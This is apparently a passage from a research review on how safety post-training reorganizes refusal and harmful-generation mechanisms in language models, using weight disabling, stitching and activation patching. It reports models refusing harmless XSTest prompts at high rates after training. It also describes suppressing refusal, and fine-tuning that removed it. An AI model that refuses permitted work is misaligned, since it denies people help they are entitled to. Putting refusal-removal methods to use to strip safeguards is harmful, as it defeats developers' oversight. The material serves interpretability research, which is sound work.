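A direction can stay the same while the weights that use it change. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the weights directly in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. In each model, they identified weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They disabled varying numbers of these weights and measured how much harmful answers and accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell. If harmful answers drop sharply while general ability changes little, harmful generation is separable. If the two fall together, they depend largely on the same weights.

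Aligned models were more separable than their pretrained counterparts in every family tested, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The method could not separate factual knowledge in the same way, so it does not work for every ability. Models kept most of their ability to recognize harmful requests and explain why they are harmful after the weights were disabled. The change therefore concerns how models produce harmful content, and a harmfulness direction inherited from pretraining could survive it.

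The Qwen base models fit this pattern less well. They were already partly separable and refused some requests, so Orgad and colleagues infer that they had undergone some alignment before their official post-training. This agrees with the Qwen team's disclosures about instruction data and synthetic text in pretraining. Across models, separability correlated strongly with refusal rate.

To see when separability arises, the researchers applied the same method to OLMo 3 7B after each of six stages of training: pretraining, midtraining, the long-text extension, SFT, DPO and RL. Separability rose gradually. Through SFT, most of it depended on refusal and disappeared when the researchers suppressed refusal. From DPO onwards, it persisted despite the suppression. They interpret this as alignment training reorganizing the weights, and point out that DPO trains a model to prefer aligned answers over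 misaligned ones.

Mistral-7B-Instruct gives this reading some support outside OLMo. It had instruction tuning but no explicit alignment training, and it showed no separability once refusal was suppressed, so instruction tuning alone does not seem to be enough. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training without a controlled experiment. The unsafe-answer rates above also complicate the explanation, because DPO, the stage at which harmful generation became separable without refusal, made both OLMo 3 branches less safe on the two benchmarks. Both findings can be true, since how often a model gives harmful answers is a different property from which weights it needs to produce them.

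The search for relevant weights started from scratch in each model, much as researchers refit a probe for each checkpoint. A useful test would be to identify the weights in the aligned model and disable the same ones in its base model. If harmful answers fell as sharply there as in the aligned model, alignment would mainly have made other functions depend less on those weights. Otherwise, it would have moved the production of harmful answers to different weights.

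### Three training methods from one base model

Comparing successive stages of post-training doesn't show whether the training objective matters, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead used three methods to train separate models from the same base, and did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization that they applied directly to the base model.

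The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to StrongREJECT requests, many of them disguised to get past refusal, and how often it refused harmless XSTest prompts.

| Training | Llama: harmful answers / harmless refused (%) | Gemma: harmful answers / harmless refused (%) | Qwen: harmful answers / harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
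| SFT | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Each model's refusal direction was computed as a difference of means over 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, every training method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, for example, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell to 0.72 in late ones. Directions recomputed from resampled prompts usually had a cosine above 0.9 with the original, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between directions. The exception is the early and middle layers of the Qwen models, where the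 cosine with the original was 0.7 to 0.8.

The length of the direction relative to the average activation at each layer also depended on the training method. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. To find which parts of the network matter for refusal, the researchers patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal, and after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three methods, so the architecture matters too.

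Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not only the data, affects how a model computes refusal. Their design is stronger than a comparison of released stages, but the data also differed between methods. SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO used 11,179 prompts because it needs a chosen and a rejected answer for each. The reasoning version had to be trained on different answers. Each method was run only once per model, so the results also do not show how much two runs of the same method would differ.

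The direction after SFT with reasoning may also be unusual because of the token position where it was measured. The Gemma and Qwen models trained this way begin every reply with reasoning, whether the request is harmful or harmless. A difference of means taken just before the reply could therefore mostly reflect harmfulness, with refusal forming later in the text. The Llama model did not always write out its reasoning, especially on direct harmful requests, yet its direction was also distinct, so position probably does not explain the whole pattern.

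The researchers also suggest that the models had already learned concepts of harmfulness in pretraining, since patching the first layer affected refusal in almost every model. This is weak evidence, because replacing all of a harmful prompt's first-layer activations with those of a harmless prompt amounts to giving the model the harmless prompt. That would reduce refusals whether or not the first layer represents harm.

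The effect of steering also depended on the training method. When the researchers steered the Gemma model trained with reasoning toward refusal, harmful answers to a set of disguised requests fell from 36.0% to 17.2% at the layers where the direction was relatively longest, but only from 38.0% to 32.8% at the layers where patching had the most effect. The same kind of steering destroyed general ability in the Llama models. After SFT, for example, accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 0%. The researchers steered each model with its own direction, so they did not test whether the base model's direction would have worked. They also did not test whether the three methods' directions are interchangeable despite their different angles, as Du and colleagues found for two separately trained Llama models.

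### Strengthened or newly organized

For evaluation awareness, the measured cosines between the base model's direction and the new one lie between 0 and 1. The cosine would be 1 if post-training only strengthened the existing direction, because the difference of means would grow longer without turning, and it would be near 0 if post-training built an unrelated mechanism. A cosine of 0.72 means that 52% of the new direction's squared length lies along the base direction and the rest is perpendicular to it. For the 32B model, the share along the base direction is 69%.

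The perpendicular part could be a feature that the base model already had but did not activate on these prompts, as in the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe. A rise in AUC at SFT could come from either a longer old direction or an added new one, since both would separate the prompts better. A refusal direction that works by the SFT stage is also ambiguous, because SFT may have connected an existing representation to refusal or created a new trigger. In either case, the difference of means would capture little refusal in a base model that rarely refuses.

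Several directions from the same base model allow a sharper comparison. Suppose two post-trained directions have cosines c₁ and c₂ with the base direction, and the parts perpendicular to it are θ apart. Their cosine with each other is then

c₁c₂ + √(1 − c₁²) · √(1 − c₂²) · cos θ

If the two models shared only the inherited part, cos θ would be 0, and two directions that each have a cosine of 0.72 with the base direction would have a cosine of 0.52 with each other. The post-trained OLMo 3 checkpoints reach 0.998, so they also share almost all of the perpendicular part. That part therefore appeared by the end of SFT and remained through DPO and RL. For models trained separately from one base, such as those of Nguyen and colleagues, a cosine clearly above c₁c₂ would mean that different methods had turned the direction the same way, perhaps because the training data were similar or because the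 base model made one solution easier to learn.

The separability results favor reorganization most clearly, because in a single lineage harmful generation depended on the weights differently after DPO than after SFT. But those results concern producing harmful answers, and the truth-probe results, which favor inheritance, concern a property that helps a model predict ordinary text. Neither set of results shows what happened to the direction that triggers refusal. Researchers could test this by steering every checkpoint with the base model's refusal direction, using the controls described earlier. If that direction caused refusals only from SFT onwards, SFT would have connected an existing direction to refusal. If it caused refusals in no checkpoint but each model's own direction did, post-training would more likely have built the trigger itself.

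## Exchanging layers and internal states between checkpoints

Comparing a direction across checkpoints can show that post-training changed something, but not whether the change affects the model's answers. Researchers can test this by replacing some layers or internal states in one checkpoint with those from another. This is possible because checkpoints of one lineage have the same architecture and descend from the same pretrained weights. If the modified checkpoint then answers like the one that supplied the parts, those parts account for the difference between the two checkpoints' answers.

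### How the two exchanges work

Model stitching combines weights from two checkpoints by running a prompt through the embedding and first ℓ layers of checkpoint A, then passing the activations unchanged into layer ℓ + 1 of checkpoint B, whose remaining layers produce the answer. Repeating this for several values of ℓ shows which layers account for a difference in behavior. If the hybrid answers like B at ℓ = 4 and like A at ℓ = 8, the weights of layers 5 to 8 account for the difference.

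Activation patching exchanges activations at chosen positions. Marks and Tegmark patched between two prompts in one model, and Laubrock patched between two checkpoints on the same prompt:

1. Run the donor checkpoint and store its residual stream after layer k at every position.
2. Run the recipient checkpoint, and after layer k replace its residual stream with the donor's at the chosen positions, such as the tokens of a text or the question that follows it.
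3. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and score the answer.

The result is the share of the difference between the checkpoints that the patch transfers:

share = (S_patched − S_recipient) / (S_donor − S_recipient)

If a base model scores 0.34, its post-trained model 3.09 and the patched base model 2.59, patching closes 82% of the gap (2.25/2.75). Patching every position after layer k is equivalent to stitching at ℓ = k, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation.

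The effect of exchanging one part of a model can depend on the rest of the model. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends testing a change in the late layers twice, once on activations from the base model's earlier layers and once on activations from the post-trained model's. If the change has a larger effect on the post-trained model's activations, it relies partly on changes that post-training made to the earlier layers. The paper also reports that models can learn identical responses yet differ in how their late layers depend on their early ones.

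### Judging whether a person wrote a text

Laubrock used these methods to ask whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it reads out the representation. The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The prompt contains the whole text, so the model does not need to recall any facts. The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters, written by people or by recent chat models.

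The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each prompt contained a text and a question about who had written it. The score was log P("AI") − log P("human"), averaged over both orders of the two options. The AUC of these scores is converted to the sensitivity d′ in the same way as for the harmfulness probes. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means human texts tended to get higher scores than AI texts. A general bias toward answering "human" shifts all scores equally, so it cannot make d′ negative.

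The table gives d′ for the answers of each base model and its post-trained version on the same plain prompt.

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
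| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Linear probes at the last position of the prompt did far better, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. A classifier using only word counts reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets, so much of this information lies in vocabulary and style, and the models' answers made little use of it.

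Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the average drop across the six families was 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that starts at chance, a drop of that size lowers the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. Averaged over three prompt wordings, the drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with every wording, so the average is much more reliable than any single entry in the table.

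The effect also appears more in graded preferences than in the answers a user would see. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Placing 16 correctly labeled examples before each text raised d′ in most of the conditions tested, so the models had partly been relying on the wrong cues. But the post-trained models still scored lower than their base models in all five comparisons.

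Post-training also changed how the models used a hint about the proportion of AI texts. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% would raise an ideal observer's log-odds of "AI" by ln 16 (2.77). The base models' log-odds shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, and those of five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general, which explains part of the increase.

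### Where the change in the answers lies

For OLMo 2 and Apertus, the decline on the textbook summaries appeared at SFT, and later stages added little. Laubrock therefore stitched each model's base and SFT checkpoints together. The table shows the Apertus results with the junction after layer 8 of 32.

| First 8 layers | Later layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Base | SFT | 0.59 |
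| SFT | Base | −0.50 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 |

Replacing the early base layers with SFT layers lowered d′ by 0.93 when the later layers were from the base model and by 0.63 when they were from the SFT model. Replacing the later layers raised d′ slightly with either set of early layers. The decline therefore came from the early layers, and the later layers may have offset part of it. In OLMo 2, the first six SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

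One of the Apertus hybrids was worse than both of its parents, so stitching itself may affect performance. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on judging whether assorted factual statements were true, a task on which SFT had barely changed performance. Those hybrids scored within 0.08 of their parents' range. However, the models did well on this task, while their authorship judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts.

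Patching at layer 16 then traced the change to the positions after the text, which held the question and the cue to answer. Exchanging the activations at these positions transferred the whole difference, while exchanging those of the text itself had almost no effect. With the base model's activations at the later positions, the Apertus SFT model rose from −0.04 to 0.41, and with the SFT model's activations there, the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42.

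Results at the lower layers were less clear-cut. In Apertus, copying the SFT model's activations for the text into the base model transferred 22% to 46% of the difference between layers 2 and 12, while in OLMo 2 it transferred none at any layer. The instruction before the text also carried part of the difference in both models. By layer 16, the question's activations already contain information from the recipient's own version of the text, so a null result from an exchange at that layer does not show that the text's representation is irrelevant.

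Laubrock found a similar result with probes. He trained a probe on one checkpoint, applied it to the other, and compared its d′ with that of a probe trained on the second checkpoint. At the text positions, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at every depth. The largest loss on the chat messages was 0.16. These messages are the most informative case because probes on the other texts were often at their maximum. At the last position of the prompt, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network, depending on the texts.

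Tsatsos moved harmfulness probes from base models to their successors with almost no loss. Those probes read the end of the request, and Laubrock's result suggests that they might transfer less well from the tokens just before the reply, where the model prepares its answer.

### Negated statements

The authorship texts are not public, so Laubrock repeated the analysis on statements from Marks and Tegmark. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training improved the models' answers. The probes had a d′ of 4.31 to 4.54 in every base and post-trained model, and 4.54 is the maximum possible with this number of statements. The table gives d′ for the models' answers.

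| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models represented whether a negated statement was true but answered "False" almost every time, and SFT corrected their answers. The Gemma base models followed the same pattern, although they put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two answer words. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models did not have this problem. Laubrock presumes that their pretraining data contained instruction-like text, which also complicates claims about refusal in base models.

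On affirmative statements about assorted facts, the base models' answers were already close to what the probes could decode, and post-training changed them little. Post-training therefore improved answers mainly where the base model represented information that its answers did not reflect.

In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −1.28 and −1.43). After SFT, a probe trained the same way tended to score the true ones higher (d′ = 0.69 and 3.05). In Bürger and colleagues' terms, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P may have been longer than the general truth direction t_G before SFT and shorter afterwards. But the probe read the last position of a prompt that asked for a judgment, so it may also have picked up the answer the model was about to give.

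Stitching located the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16. From about the middle of the network, the positions after the statement carried it in all four models that Laubrock patched. Below that point, the models differed in how much of the repair the statement's own activations could transfer to the base model:

- OLMo 2: up to 82%, at layer 12
- Gemma 3 12B: up to 45%, at layer 12
- Apertus: up to 23%, at layer 14
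- Gemma 3 4B: up to 19%, at layer 11

The OLMo 2 result is evidence against the simple view that pretraining supplies the representation and post-training only changes the readout. SFT changed how the model encoded the statement, and the base model's later layers could use the new encoding correctly. The same happened when the statement came before the question, so the change did not depend on knowing the task while reading the statement. Probes at the last position could not have revealed this change because they scored at their maximum both before and after SFT.

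Laubrock also tested judgments of whether hotel reviews were genuine. Probes separated real from fake reviews well, with a d′ of at least 2.5, but all the models answered poorly, and post-training made their answers slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. Patching located the change at the question in only two of four tests. The evidence for a change in readout is therefore strongest for negation.

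### Two thousand labeled judgments

Post-training made authorship judgments worse and judgments of negated statements better. The training data may explain this difference. OLMo 2's SFT data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and a search found no requests to judge authorship. The search used fixed patterns and could have missed differently worded requests, so Laubrock tested the explanation by changing the data.

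Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions were also trained on about 2,000 judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a German news text. The labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype, with the more formal half of the texts labeled AI-written. Another version was trained on the same texts with a question about their topic instead of their authorship. The table gives d′ for the authorship answers, averaged over three runs.

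| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook texts but made them worse than chance on chat messages. The properties that distinguish AI-written news also distinguish human-written chat messages to some extent, and a word-count classifier trained on the news texts ranked the chat messages backwards too. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to use a news signal that the base model already represented. Across the 300 chat messages, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a probe that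 Laubrock trained on news in the base model, compared with 0.04 for the version fine-tuned on random labels.

Probes for the text positions transferred between the base model and the fine-tuned versions with a loss of at most 0.02, except in one case where it was 0.15. At the last position, where the model answers, the loss on newspaper segments was 0.22 without added judgments, 0.86 with random labels and 2.09 with correct ones. Random labels thus changed the internal states at this position without improving the answers, so the amount of change there is a poor measure of what a model learned.

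The experiment shows that a small training signal can determine how a model uses information it already represents, but not why the official SFT made authorship judgments worse. The version without added judgments did not reproduce that decline, perhaps because it used 2% of the conversations and trained only a small set of added weights.

### Earlier results on toxicity and entity tracking

Two studies from 2024 led many researchers to expect that fine-tuning leaves existing structure in place. One of them, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, showed that DPO made a model less toxic without removing the vectors that promote toxic text. The trained model bypassed these vectors, so this is a result about readout.

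*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where in a text, in a model and in versions of it fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics. All of them used largely the same circuit, a small set of components that together perform the task. When run inside the fine-tuned versions, the original model's circuit outperformed the whole original model. The study attributes the gain mainly to better handling of information about the correct entity's position.

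Later work accepts both findings but draws narrower conclusions from them. Laubrock treats them as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, then uses the stitching results to qualify it. Post-training changed early and middle layers and substantially altered the quality of some judgments, so its effects were not limited to style or to the last stage of processing.

Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged a different kind of internal state in *KV-Cache Patching* and found that the type of behavior matters too. When a model generates text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token at every layer, and uses them to compute attention for later tokens. Loos and Eberle replaced one model's stored keys and values with another's. They fine-tuned each of three instruction-tuned models on 12 narrow tasks, such as answering in German, refusing every request or extracting structured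 records.

Conventions, such as answering in German, mostly moved with the keys and values stored for the prompt. A model that received the fine-tuned model's store largely adopted them, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it received the starting model's store. Skills such as record extraction mostly stayed with the weights that generated the answer. Entity tracking is a skill, so evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit for it may not apply to refusal.

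### Exchanges on harmful requests

None of the authorship or truth experiments involves a harmful request. The closest design is in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which describes a way to exchange the activations of selected neurons, called safety neurons, between an aligned model and its SFT or pretrained predecessor. The procedure repeats for every generated token:

1. Run the DPO model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
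2. Run the predecessor on the same text with those activations in place of its own.
3. Add the predecessor's next token to the text and start again.

The repetition lets an exchange affect a whole free-form answer, while Laubrock scored only one answer word. If a pretrained model became safer this way, that would show that the rest of its computation can turn the aligned model's neuron activations into safe replies. But like the backward transfer of refusal vectors, it would not show that the pretrained model produces these activations itself.

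Researchers who patch activations on harmful requests need to control for which request the activations come from. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. Inserting activations from the model before this fine-tuning could restore refusals. At layer 27, activations from a different harmful prompt restored refusal in 90% to 95% of cases, while activations from a harmless prompt never did. Harmless prompts restored refusal in at most 10% of cases at any layer tested. So by layer 27, the inserted activations carried a general tendency to refuse that did not depend on the particular request. In middle layers, activations from a different harmful prompt restored only about half as much refusal.

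Both models in that test had received safety training at some point, so the result shows how a refusing model passes a decision to its late layers, but not whether the decision has a precursor in pretraining.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied two pairs of models. In each pair, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a less aligned one and counted refusals on prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. In a test with 100 such harmful prompts, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and copying all the attention weights produced 8. The model with the copied MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. Copying all the weights would presumably have produced 100 refusals on the harmful prompts, since the safety-trained model had refused all of them, so about a third of the refusals needed both kinds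 of weights.

Zong and colleagues also report that layers 8 to 11 contributed most, because all six searches for the most useful block of MLP layers chose them first. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, since on the 100 prompts that block alone produced 13 refusals and the next best produced 11. In two of the six searches, several blocks tied on refusals and a secondary score decided the choice.

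Neither pair consists of a base model and its own assistant. In one pair the less aligned model was a distilled reasoning model, and in the other the safety-trained model came from an instruction-tuned Llama. The experiment therefore concerns where later safety training puts refusal and leaves open whether a pretrained model's layers could supply part of it.

### From questions to refusals

Laubrock found a gap between representation and answer in authorship judgments. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in chat models, which could represent a request as harmful and still accept it. The gap in refusal might therefore also lie at the positions after the text. In a chat model, these positions hold the template tokens, where Minder and colleagues found many chat-specific features. Laubrock used no template and still found the change after the text, which suggests that these positions matter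 because the model prepares its answer there, regardless of which tokens they hold.

But refusal is only partly comparable to these judgments. A base model that judges authorship is answering a question in the prompt, but a harmful request doesn't ask whether it is harmful. The base model therefore has no question to misread, and it may never judge harmfulness at all, even if its activations contain the information.

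The training data differ too. Laubrock searched SFT data and found no authorship judgments, whereas developers include many examples of refusal in SFT. Negation is therefore the better comparison, and it suggests that post-training would teach the model to use harmfulness information it already has. But examples of refusal could also teach cues that fail on other kinds of request, just as correct labels for news made judgments of chat messages worse than chance in the training study. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts would fit this account, though no one has tested it this way.

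Arditi and colleagues found that base models already express the refusal direction, but researchers cannot assume that the representation of harm stays fixed. SFT changed how OLMo 2 encoded negated statements, even though probes scored perfectly before and after.

A direct test would give a base model and its chat model the same dialogue prompt, with plain labels for the two speakers, and exchange their activations only at the tokens of the request. Exchanging them at one middle layer is not enough, because attention in earlier layers has already passed information from the receiving model's own version of the request to later tokens. Loos and Eberle's key-value exchange avoids this problem because it can replace the request's keys and values at every layer.

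If the chat model still refused harmful requests when given the base model's activations for them, the pretrained representation of harm would be sufficient for refusal. If its refusals disappeared, post-training would have changed the representation in a way the refusal mechanism needs. Putting the chat model's request activations into the base model would show whether a better representation makes the base model refuse more. Both exchanges should include activations from harmless requests as a control, since a mismatch between the parts of a hybrid model might also change its behavior.
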